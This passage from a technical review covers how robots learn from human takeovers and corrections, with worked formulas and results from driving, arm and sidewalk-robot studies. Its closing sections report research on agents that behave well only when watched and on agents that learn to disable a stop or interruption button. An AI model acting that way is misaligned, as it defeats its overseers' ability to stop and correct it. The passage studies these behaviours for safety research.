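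The car succeeded more often when corrections were copied to a wider range of earlier starting times. With one copy of each correction, moved half a second earlier, it succeeded in 75.3 per cent of the reconstructed scenes. With copies up to 1.5 seconds earlier it succeeded in 75.9 per cent, and with copies up to 2.5 seconds earlier, 81.5 per cent. In one scene, the car hit a pedestrian when the original network was driving, having braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared. With the retrained network it braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and stopped in time.

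Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used words instead of an earlier manoeuvre to correct their driving network's behaviour just before a takeover. The network first produces a short description of what to do and why, then a path and speed that follow from it. Nobody knows what the supervisor would have done in the last second before the takeover, so there is no action to copy. But the cause of the takeover is known, so the team trained the network to produce a warning for that second, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision".

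Adding these warnings increased the average time to collision (the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed) from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The share of routes completed without a violation hardly changed (68.0 against 68.4 per cent). All of this took place in simulation, with a program as the supervisor.

### Needless takeovers and missed hazards

Moving a correction earlier makes things worse if the takeover was unnecessary. Ren and colleagues reduce this damage by replacing a recorded path only when the replacement scores clearly higher, and by changing only the six seconds before a takeover. When they removed both limits, the method changed 78 per cent of the targets in those six seconds, up from 34 per cent, and success fell from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent.

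Too many takeovers also deprive the robot of experience. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how much bad driving the supervisor tolerated. A supervisor that intervened too readily used more human data and kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from. One that was too passive hardly intervened, so the car received neither warnings nor examples. A supervisor between these extremes worked best. Zhao, Jin and colleagues, whose work with robot arms is described below, also found that intervening at every small mistake slowed training, and they wrote instructions for their operators on when to step in.

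Missed problems are harder to repair because the log doesn't record them. In the planner-tuning experiments, Wang and colleagues imitated an unfocused or inexperienced supervisor by using only the takeovers where the robot had got stuck. They left out those where it was slow or jerky, and *APPL* (2021) points out that an inattentive person may miss these problems. Leaving them out only slowed the robot, which still finished the physical courses faster than with its default settings but not as fast as with all the takeovers.

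If the missed problem is a collision, the crash can serve as the label. Zhu and colleagues let the simulated car drive without a supervisor and automatically graded every crash as level 4. Without these extra drives, the share of highway drives that ended early rose from 34 to 50 per cent. On a real vehicle, the same labels would require real crashes, and a near miss that nobody noticed would still count as good driving.

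### Corrections that make things worse

A prompt takeover helps little if the person then controls the robot badly. In their study of when people step in, Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked the quality of about 40,000 corrective actions. All eight people supervising the simulated arms were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Depending on the participant, between 51.8 and 69.9 per cent of the corrections were better than the action the robot would have taken, so roughly a third to a half were no improvement.

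The team also estimated how long each action would take to lead to success, compared with the best available action. Actions in ordinary demonstrations took 1.9 times as long on average, and actions during takeovers took 3.2 times as long. In 30 per cent of the takeovers, the arm ended up further from its goal. These estimates come from a value function the team trained with its own reference policy, and they may overstate the delay when a person, for example, grasps an object from the other side.

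Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. Its bonus for steps under human control enters only the Q-values that guide the policy:

guiding value = reward + bonus + discount factor × ordinary value of the next state.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the bonus is 0.1, and the state after a corrected step has an ordinary value of 0.5. The corrected step then has an ordinary value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and a guiding value of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The robot's own step just before the takeover has a guiding value of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, the same as without any bonus. With only one set of values, that step's value would be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which would reward the failure.

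The policy learns to choose actions with high guiding values and also to copy the corrections, with a small weight of about 0.1. As takeovers become rarer, fewer of the steps it trains on include the bonus, so the ordinary reward gradually has more influence on what it learns. This lets the robot drop a clumsy correction once it has found something better.

A real two-armed robot using Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with plain copying of the corrections never succeeded. The closest test to navigation used a simulated 20-by-20 grid, with a noisy program as the supervisor. In that test, the version with two sets of values found an efficient route to the goal, while the version with one set got stuck.

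### Copying people only where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that the quality of human control varies within a single task. When people taught a robot arm to hang a decorative knot on a hook, they moved almost the same way each time while picking up the knot, but their movements varied a lot near the hook. Their method, SiLRI, copies people closely where their actions agree and relies on the reward where they don't.

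A network learns the average human action in each state and how much the actions vary. The robot may differ from that average by a squared distance of up to

limit = 6 × spread + 0.1.

With a spread of 0.02, the limit is 0.22. With a spread of 0.2, it is 1.3. Suppose the robot's action differs from the average by a squared distance of 0.5. In the first state this exceeds the limit, so the imitation weight λ for that state goes up. In the second it doesn't, so the weight falls towards zero. The policy then minimises

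[−Q-value + λ × (squared distance from the average human action)] ÷ (λ + 1).

If λ is 9, imitation has nine times the weight of the Q-value. If λ is 0, only the Q-value counts.

In the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100 per cent after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 per cent as poor corrections accumulated. In a bin-closing task, a version with a fixed imitation weight learned just as quickly at first but later got worse for the same reason. The team also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a pushing task. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 per cent, while HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent and at worst dropped to about 40. This comparison covered only two operators and one task, so it gives only an indication of how much skill matters.

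People can be consistently wrong, however. Drivers who always brake to get a car out of trouble would produce a small spread, so SiLRI would copy them closely even when braking is wrong. Hug-DRL weights human guidance by whether the critic rates the person's action above the robot's, so it could in principle discount this habit, but only once the critic is reliable.

Almost all the evidence on poor corrections comes from robot arms, while most of the evidence on delay comes from real or simulated vehicles. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants moved an arm in three dimensions with an unusual controller while watching two camera views. Most drivers have far more practice with a steering wheel, so a smaller share of their corrections may be poor. Delay probably does more harm on the road, because a moving car gets closer to the obstacle while the person thinks, which a stuck arm does not.

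### Why simulated experts hide these faults

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used a program as the supervisor. PPL's simulated expert took over as soon as the forecast showed trouble. If a program like this supervised the delivery robot and reacted within one step, it would take over at step 12, leaving no stretch of six unlabelled steps. RLIF's penalty would fall on step 11, where the mistake began. A method that penalizes a single step therefore looks better with such a supervisor than with a person. The program also doesn't get distracted, and it corrects the same mistake the same way every time.

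Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated supervisors may not behave like people. Programmers can make a simulated supervisor respond late, as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) does when testing RLIF and another method, RIFT. Gao and colleagues' program waits half a second before taking over from a car that fails to slow down. But a fixed delay is easier to learn from than a person's delay, which varies with attention and trust.

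The choice of simulated supervisor can change which method appears best. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six learning methods with four human supervisors, then repeated the comparison with three programs in their place. A program that intervened whenever the robot's action was bad gave HG-DAgger an advantage. One that intervened at random made a method that simply adds corrections to the replay buffer look better than it had with people. Only a program that intervened when progress stalled, and whose timing the team had tuned on human data, produced the same ranking of all six methods as the human supervisors. Its corrections were also deliberately imperfect, coming from a policy that completed the task only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

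## How is guidance pooled across occasions, people and robots?

A late or clumsy correction does less harm if the robot can weigh it against many others. These may come from the same person on other days, from other people, or from people supervising other robots. The designer has to decide how much each piece of guidance should count.

### Making a few human steps count

DAgger adds each round of labelled steps to the earlier ones and gives them all the same weight. This works less well when the robot's own driving is part of the data too, because supervisors take over less as the robot improves. Suppose a robot has stored 500 steps of human corrections and 9,500 steps of its own driving, and each update uses 100 steps. A random draw contains about 5 human steps, while PVP's equal draw from two buffers contains 50:

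| | Steps stored | Random draw | Equal draw | Change in each step's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 500 | 5 | 50 | × 10 |
| Robot | 9,500 | 95 | 50 | × 0.53 |

With the equal draw, a human step counts 19 times as much as a robot step. If the robot drives on alone until it has stored 99,500 steps, the ratio rises to 199. A single bad correction then has a lot of influence, and the robot keeps practising the same few situations.

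Lin and colleagues describe two other ways to use scarce corrections. HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms, stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so an update can draw it from either store. E2HiL selects steps by how much they are likely to change the randomness of the policy.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the data more finely. Their method, Sirius, trains robot arms by behaviour cloning and gives every step a weight that depends on its class:

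weight = share the class should have ÷ share it actually has.

Corrections should make up half of the total. The 15 robot steps before each takeover should make up none of it, because the operator took about two seconds to react to a mistake. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps fill the rest. Suppose the 500 corrective steps came from 20 takeovers, and the robot also has 2,500 steps of demonstrations:

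| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,500 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 500 | 4% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Robot steps just before a takeover | 300 | 2.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 9,200 | 73.6% | 30% | 0.41 |

Sirius can safely copy many of the robot's own steps because every recorded run ended in success, with the operator rescuing any that were going wrong.

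Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8 per cent higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the real arm. In simulation, giving corrections a share of one half worked best, because a smaller share makes too little use of them and a larger one leaves too little variety. Each task had only one operator, and the team trained each method only once on the real arm, so the best share may differ for another robot or a more erratic supervisor.

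They also tested which recordings a robot can discard. They limited the memory to 500 runs, although the two simulated tasks had produced more than 3,000 and more than 1,600. Of five deletion rules, only deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first did as well as keeping everything. Training also reached 90 per cent success in half the time. A delivery robot that drives for months could probably use a similar rule, since most of what it records is uneventful.

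### Three trainers and one action

The quality of guidance also depends on who gives it. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, some people's corrections improved on the robot's action noticeably more often than other people's did. A robot with several trainers therefore needs an estimate of how reliable each one is.

Suppose three people judge whether a robot's action was good. They are right 90, 70 and 55 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If a person is right with probability C, their approval multiplies the odds that the action was good by C ÷ (1 − C), and their disapproval divides the odds by the same number. This number is 9 for the first trainer, 2.33 for the second and 1.22 for the third. With even odds at the start, the results are:

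| 90% trainer | 70% trainer | 55% trainer | Probability that the action was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 96% |
| good | good | bad | 95% |
| good | bad | good | 83% |
| good | bad | bad | 76% |

In the last row, a majority vote would reject an action that is probably good. Over many actions, the majority is right 82 per cent of the time, less often than the best trainer alone. The weighted rule is right 90 per cent of the time, as often as the best trainer, because the other two can never outweigh that person. The other two trainers are still useful because their judgements show how certain the robot can be, and they can judge actions that the best trainer did not.

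Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, combine ratings by multiplying the evidence in this way. Their learner also has to work out how reliable each trainer is. It first estimates the probability P that an action was the best one, using its own experience of rewards and the trainer's ratings so far. It then calculates

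reliability = [P × approvals + (1 − P) × disapprovals] ÷ all ratings.

If a trainer approved an action eight times and disapproved of it twice, and P is 0.9, the reliability is (7.2 + 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.74. The learner uses this number to improve P, repeats the calculation, and averages the results over the situations it encounters.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. The estimates of the trainers' accuracy converged to the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed all eight were right 80 per cent of the time. A trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent of the time, because the learner could reverse the advice, while a trainer who is right half the time provides no information.

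This calculation relies on rewards to check the trainers. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, do without them and assume instead that more than half of the trainers are better than chance. The software keeps a running total of evidence for and against each trainer:

trust = (evidence for + 1) ÷ (evidence for + evidence against + 2).

Each trainer's estimate starts at 0.5. Multiplying odds can go badly wrong while the estimates are rough, so the software mixes the result with a weighted vote, which is less sensitive to errors in them. The vote's share of the mixture is 2 ÷ (total evidence + 2), averaged over the trainers. In the last row of the table, the weights are 0.9 for "good" and 0.7 + 0.55 = 1.25 for "bad", so the vote gives "good" 42 per cent. Multiplying the odds gives 76 per cent. With 8 points of evidence on each trainer, the vote's share is 0.2, and the mixture gives "good"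 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 42 = 69 per cent.

The software therefore accepts the action, but without much confidence. The gap between 69 and 31 per cent is 0.38, so the first trainer gains 0.38 points of evidence in their favour and each of the others gets 0.38 against. The second trainer's trust falls from 70 to 67 per cent. If the robot meets the same situation again, the software recalculates the mixture with the updated trust values. "Good" now gets 73 per cent, a gap of 0.46. The software has a 54 per cent chance (1 minus the gap) of asking the trainers again instead of relying on their old answers.

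With 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, this mixture was more accurate than majority voting, weighted voting or multiplying odds alone. However, the software can check trainers only against one another, so if most of them share a misconception, it will learn to rate the person who is right as unreliable.

Neither method is ready for a robot on a real pavement. Both keep separate records for every combination of state and action, which isn't possible with camera images and continuous steering. Both also use one reliability value per trainer for all situations, although someone may judge the robot's behaviour well in open corridors but badly in crowds.

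### Choosing between two drivers

Steering commands are harder to combine than ratings. If one person steers 20 degrees left to avoid a pillar and another steers 20 degrees right, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into it.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA-DAgger*, therefore choose one expert's command when two experts disagree. They trained a policy for autonomous racing with several imperfect experts, who took turns supervising it and correcting it when necessary. Before adding the corrections to the training data, the software removes unsafe ones by comparing the margin around the car at successive steps:

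safety score = next margin − (1 − γ) × current margin,

where the margin is the squared distance to the nearest obstacle minus the squared minimum safe distance, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the minimum is 1 metre and γ is 0.5. If the car goes from 3 metres away to 2 in one step, the margin falls from 8 to 3, and the score is 3 − 4 = −1. The car is still at a safe distance, but it is approaching too fast. A negative score ends the drive, and the software also deletes several earlier steps because the mistake probably began before the score turned negative.

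If the remaining data contain different commands for similar situations, the software keeps the command of the expert with the better scores for safety and progress. The resulting policy drove better than both the experts it learned from and a policy trained with HG-DAgger. This approach works well in racing, where progress and safety are easy to measure. It would be harder to score two ways of passing a group of people on a pavement.

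### Errors and tastes

The reliability methods assume that each question has one correct answer. But if one driver prefers to take a bend at 70 kilometres an hour and another at 90, neither has made an error. A method based on agreement would mark one of them as unreliable, and an average of 80 might suit neither.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes an assistance system that learns a separate speed profile for each driver. The system controls only the car's speed, which the driver can change with the pedals or by adjusting the set speed. Earlier research by the same group had found that most interventions in normal driving were matters of preference, and that individual drivers intervened repeatedly at particular places but not at every similar place. The system therefore adjusts the speed at the places where a driver intervened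 instead of learning a general driving style.

After a pedal intervention, the system extends the driver's speed profile backwards by up to three seconds to allow for a late reaction. It then averages this profile with its own, because people tend to overreact, and smooths the result. If the system would drive at 70 and the driver prefers 80, it will drive at about 75 next time. If the driver speeds up to 80 again, the following drive will be at 77.5. Changes to the set speed take full effect on the next drive.

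In a driving simulator, 43 people tested the standard system and then the adaptive one on a 4.5-kilometre country road:

| | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of time using the pedals | 22% | 12% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 40% | 12% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive system's speed. Everyone tried the standard system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Part of the fall in the last row also comes from the researchers counting only new set-speed changes, because the adaptive system remembers earlier ones. The preference for the learned speeds is still too consistent to dismiss.

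The system also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to correct the results. The researchers suggest learning only from interventions that a driver repeats at the same place over several drives. Repetition helps distinguish preferences from mistakes. A driver who speeds up on the same straight every day probably prefers to go faster there, whereas a single touch of the pedal may be a slip.

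Averaging makes most sense for repeated, noisy judgements of the same thing, such as how far a robot was from a wall. If several actions would work, the robot should choose one rather than average them. Personalising is appropriate when people consistently want different things and each person's preference affects only that person. This is true of a passenger's comfort, but not of the speed at which a car passes a school. The adaptive system could exceed the speed limit if the driver had done so before, so personal settings need fixed safety limits. There is even less reason to match a delivery robot's driving style to its operator's preferences, because the robot's driving affects pedestrians.

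### Few supervisors, many robots

When many robots share a policy, a correction to one can improve them all, but one person can't watch a hundred robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few supervisors among a large fleet. At every step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the unassisted robot with the highest score. The supervisor stays for a minimum time to prevent constant switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free.

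The team's best rule, C.U.R., helps robots in this order:

1. robots that are stuck or have fallen and need someone to reset them
2. robots whose networks disagree about what to do
3. robots that are likely to get stuck or fall soon.

At the start of training, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy would soon get them stuck again. The supervisors' time is better spent showing other robots what to do.

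To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues measure

return on human effort = (supervisors ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time).

Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 2,000 tasks, for one point each, and the supervisors help for 50,000 steps. The team counts human time in hundreds of steps and adds one, which gives 501. The return is the number of supervisors per robot times the points divided by that total, so it is 0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 501, or about 0.4. If a better rule gets the same number of tasks done with 25,000 steps of help, the return is about 0.8.

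In simulations with 100 robots and 10 programs as supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other rules. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. With four real arms pushing blocks and two human supervisors, C.U.R. did only slightly better than the other rules. Hoque and colleagues think one reason is that people choose freely between equally good pushes. The networks then predict different pushes, and the robot requests help it doesn't need. The method also assumes that supervisors are equally skilled, understand each scene immediately and lose no time switching between robots. A person who has just steered one robot through a crowd would struggle to meet these assumptions.

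Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) designed *IIFL* for supervisors who do the same task in different ways. Its policy can represent several good actions at once, and they developed a measure of uncertainty to suit it. In a real block-pushing task, IIFL achieved 4.5 times the return on human effort of earlier methods, but it required more computation.

The software can also learn its priorities from an operator. In Swamy, Reddy and colleagues' *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), a person first supervises four robots and chooses freely which one to control. A network learns a score for each robot's situation, assuming that

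probability of choosing a robot = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all robots.

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person would choose the first robot 61 per cent of the time. The software then applies the learned scores to twelve robots and connects the person to the one with the highest score.

This formula compares robots with each other. An operator can help only one robot at a time, so a robot that is passed over for one in worse trouble may still need help. A simpler model that assumed every unchosen robot was fine matched a simulated operator's choice 32 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the comparative model. In a study, twelve people guided twelve robots through a video-game maze with hazards. They did significantly better when the software chose the robot for them.

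### Learning from other robots' successes

Even with good allocation, more robots usually require more supervisors. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robot arms that needed human demonstrations and takeovers only to train the first policy. After that, people reset the workspace and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and the arms learned from each other's successes.

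When an arm fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the attempt. It finds the most similar stretches, typically ten, in the fleet's successful attempts and trains the shared policy on them more often. Sirius also gives extra weight to difficult moments, but its examples of what to do come from a person rather than from another robot's success. With 96 arms, the success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured on two arms that had collected none of the training data.

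A sidewalk fleet could only partly copy this. Dropping a phone does little harm, but a delivery robot should not have to hit a pedestrian to identify which successful drives are relevant. The fleet would have to use takeovers or near misses as its failures.

### From 281 robots to one

In June 2026, He and colleagues presented FlowPilot, a sidewalk navigation policy trained on a large amount of fleet data and a small number of human takeovers. The robot has one colour camera and satellite positioning, but no map. The policy plans the next four seconds of movement. Its training data included public recordings from many kinds of robots and 300 hours in which people remotely drove 281 sidewalk robots in different cities.

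Data from many robots help a policy cope with new places, but the robots' cameras and mechanics differ slightly, so the policy may be imprecise on any particular robot. He and colleagues first train the policy on the pooled data, then adjust it with data from human takeovers on the robot that will use it.

The software groups the recorded paths into 64 typical ones to preserve different ways of passing an obstacle. The policy scores these paths and refines them to fit the scene. It can then give high scores to passing on the left and on the right without averaging the two.

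During the second stage, a person watches the planned path on a screen and takes over when it looks unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover gives a preference pair, with the person's path ahead of the robot's plan. Training then makes three changes:

1. It raises the score of the typical path closest to the person's and lowers the score of the one closest to the robot's plan, using the same kind of logistic comparison as PPL.
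2. It teaches the policy to reproduce the person's path. It does not push the policy away from the rejected path, because this could also spoil good paths nearby.
3. It penalises large departures from the original policy, so that a few corrections don't erase what the policy learned from the fleet.

The real takeovers amounted to about 13,000 frames, compared with 19.4 million in the fleet recordings. He and colleagues then tested the policy before and after this tuning on 16 real routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometres:

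| Real routes | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distance under human control | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Takeovers, normalised by distance | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| Share of distance with considerate behaviour | 90.4% | 92.8% |

If each version drove every route once, the person controlled the robot for about 56 metres before tuning and 34 metres afterwards. A few difficult encounters or a more cautious supervisor can change such small totals a lot. But there were also fewer takeovers after tuning in a further 17.8 kilometres of driving at dusk and at night.

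The simulated tests were larger, with 300 drives per entry, each over 20 metres of sidewalk with obstacles. They included a basic robot and two altered versions with different cameras and handling. A program took over when the planned path averaged more than a metre from a reference path, or when the robot came close to an obstacle or the edge of the sidewalk.

| Robot and policy | Reached the end | Collided | Left the sidewalk |
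|---|---|---|---|
| Basic robot, before tuning | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| Basic robot, HG-DAgger | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Basic robot, FlowPilot's tuning | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| First altered robot, before tuning | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| First altered robot, FlowPilot's tuning | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Second altered robot, before tuning | 24% | 21% | 1% |
| Second altered robot, FlowPilot's tuning | 35% | 49% | 16% |

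FlowPilot's tuning raised the success rate on all three robots. HG-DAgger used the same takeovers on the basic robot but made the original policy worse. When the team removed the penalty for departing from that policy, FlowPilot's tuning also made it worse, and success fell to 29 per cent. The pooled knowledge was therefore easy to lose, and protecting it mattered at least as much as adding the corrections.

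The tuned robots also left the sidewalk more often, and the second altered robot collided more than twice as often as before. Much of this increase came from drives that would previously have timed out. Before tuning, that robot ran out of time in about 54 per cent of its drives, a figure inferred by subtracting the other outcomes from the total. After tuning it no longer stalled, but its success rate rose by only 11 percentage points, and the rest of the former timeouts became collisions or departures from the sidewalk. Fewer stalls help a company that pays supervisors to free stuck robots, but a stalled robot is usually less dangerous than one that drives into something. A fleet operator would need to check each kind of failure on each kind of robot before installing a policy with a higher overall success rate.

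## Does the robot learn to navigate, or to depend on its supervisor?

A robot that gets credit for its supervisor's help may learn to provoke takeovers. A penalty on takeovers can prevent this, but only if it is neither too small nor too large.

Suppose a delivery robot comes close to a kerb on its way to a customer. It earns 10 points for arriving and has three choices:

- It can steer away by itself. The careful turn costs 2 points in lost time, and a nervous supervisor takes over anyway 5 per cent of the time.
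- It can drive straight on and wait for a rescue. The supervisor always takes over in time and loses none.
- It can stay where it is and earn nothing.

If every takeover costs p points, the average returns are 8 − 0.05p, 10 − p and 0:

| Penalty p | Steer away | Wait for a rescue | Stay put | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | dependence |
| 5 | 7.75 | 5 | 0 | competence |
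| 200 | −2 | −190 | 0 | excessive caution |

Steering away is the best choice for any penalty between about 2.1 and 160. Needless takeovers narrow this range to between 4 and 16 if the supervisor interrupts half of the robot's good turns. If the supervisor interrupts more than 80 per cent of them, every penalty fails, because good driving then scores only slightly better than waiting for a rescue. Li and colleagues saw both kinds of failure with HACO when they removed its takeover penalty or made it the same for every takeover.

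### A drone that relied on its safeguard

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured something close to the kerb example. Their supervisor was a program called a safety filter, which changed a simulated drone's commands just enough to keep it within limits on position, speed and tilt. The drone had to follow a figure of eight and could earn up to 250 points. In training, it lost a penalty weight times the squared size of each correction. The team then tested it with and without the filter:

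| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The four versions are hard to tell apart with the filter on, and a weight of 1 looks best, but that version can barely follow the course once the filter is off. The task doesn't require a filter, since drones trained without one scored between 207 and 229 on their own. A large penalty removed most of the dependence, but drones trained with it still sometimes broke the limits when the filter was off.

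Such dependence does little harm if the safeguard is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter can perform as well in the end as one trained to obey the safety limits itself, provided the filter stays on. A software filter can stay on a robot permanently, but robots are usually trained with a human supervisor so that they can eventually work without one.

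### Avoiding danger and avoiding takeovers

A takeover penalty teaches the robot to avoid takeovers, which match the real dangers only if the supervisor sees every hazard and steps in only when necessary. If a hedge hides a driveway from the supervisor, the robot can cross it at full speed without a penalty. If the supervisor takes over whenever a dog appears, the robot may learn to avoid a safe street. If the supervisor looks away half the time, the average penalty for driving too close to the kerb is halved.

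A robot that can tell whether anyone is watching might learn to behave well only when watched. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test for this. A simulated agent can observe whether a supervisor is present, and it loses points for crossing a yellow tile only when one is. It should treat the tile the same way in both cases, but the reward gives it no reason to avoid the tile when the supervisor is absent.

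### What a lack of takeovers leaves open

Even a supervisor who spots every danger may tell the robot little about where to go. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* makes this precise. Each policy can be described by the share of time it spends on each action in each state, counting later steps less. These shares are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the fewest takeovers may lie at a single corner of the solid or along a whole edge or side, where many policies tie.

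If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot deviates from the one best action, the robot can avoid takeovers only by driving perfectly. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action in one place, many policies tie for the fewest takeovers, and these may include policies that never go anywhere. The paper measures how informative a supervisor is by the gap in true reward between the best and worst of the tied policies. When the gap is small, any policy that avoids takeovers is nearly as good as the best of them. No rule for choosing among tied policies is right for every task.

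A simulated lunar lander shows the problem. The supervisor stepped in only when the craft came down too fast near the ground. RLIF, which learns only to avoid takeovers, kept the craft away from the ground. The paper's own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy, such as one that copied demonstrations, and maximises the discounted sum of

−(1 for a takeover) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy).

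With a small ω, avoiding takeovers comes first, and the earlier policy settles what the supervisor leaves open. This craft landed.

The paper proves that staying close to the earlier policy in this way never increases the takeover rate, and reduces it unless it was already as low as possible. It also proves that, as ω approaches zero, RIFT chooses among the takeover-free policies by rewarding actions that the earlier policy was likely to take. RLIF has no such reward and favours more random behaviour. The proofs assume that the learner can represent every policy, including random ones, and that the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and action. The second proof also assumes that some policy never causes a takeover.

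The first guarantee covers takeovers but not navigation, so the earlier policy has to contain some knowledge of the task. When the team used an earlier policy trained only on the takeover signal, that policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed the success rate.

The team also broke its own assumptions by making the simulated supervisor unreliable. These are the lander's success rates after training, with the supervisor removed:

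| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Needless stop in 90% of flights | 67% | 91% |
| Needless stop in 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

Missed stops only weaken the signal. If a supervisor misses 99 out of every 100 necessary stops, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.01. Needless stops harm RIFT more because they end the flight, so the learner gets no data on what would have happened next. The experiments involved no human supervisors, whose mistakes would probably be less regular.

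Ending the episode at a takeover can also act as a hidden penalty. In one test, the team set the takeover penalty to zero but had the algorithm count no reward after a takeover. The policy still learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate collapsed. Kendall et al. and ReIL cut off future reward on purpose, but a designer who does so by accident may get a more cautious robot than the stated penalty alone would produce.

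### When a takeover should teach nothing

If the reward already describes the task correctly, it may be better for the robot to ignore takeovers when learning. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner considers the outside work more important.

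They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the best actions for the task without them. Such a learner neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Whether an algorithm has this property depends on its update. Q-learning uses the target from the first section, which contains the highest Q-value in the next state. An on-policy relative called Sarsa instead uses the action that the robot really carries out next:

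Sarsa target = reward + discount factor × (Q-value of the next executed action)

Suppose a robot takes a short route, earns 1 point and arrives beside the kerb. Driving on from there has a Q-value of 10 and stopping has a Q-value of 2. The person presses the stop button. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and an old estimate of 10 for the short route, the updates are:

| Rule | Target | New estimate for the short route |
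|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 9.28 |

If the person stops the robot there half the time and the other values stay the same, Sarsa's estimate settles at about 6.4. Sarsa then ranks a detour worth 8 above the short route, while Q-learning still ranks the short route higher. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe Sarsa, which updates its estimate using a next action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one executed.

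Their proof for Q-learning holds in the limit of endless training. It requires a finite number of states, each reachable from all the others, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state, while increasingly choosing the one with the highest Q-value. A stop button that always works can prevent this exploration, because the robot never finds out what happens if it drives on. The theorem therefore lets the button fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Few people would accept a stop button that can fail beside a real kerb. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks or continuous steering.

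The result also doesn't suit methods such as HACO and RLIF, where the robot learns about good driving mainly from takeovers and would have little left to learn from if it ignored them.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the outcome also depends on which action the log records. If the log records "drive on" at a step where the person stopped the robot, even Q-learning will treat the interruption as part of the environment and take it into account. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' algorithm learned from such records, which paired the drone's proposed command with the result of the filter's correction.

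Langlois and Everitt also tested the learners on two of Leike and colleagues' tasks. In one, the direct path led through a cell where the agent had a 50 per cent chance of being held until the episode ended. The agent could disable this interruption by pressing a button, but reaching it required a longer path. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa did not. Safe Sarsa is on-policy, so a learner need not be off-policy to be indifferent to interruption.

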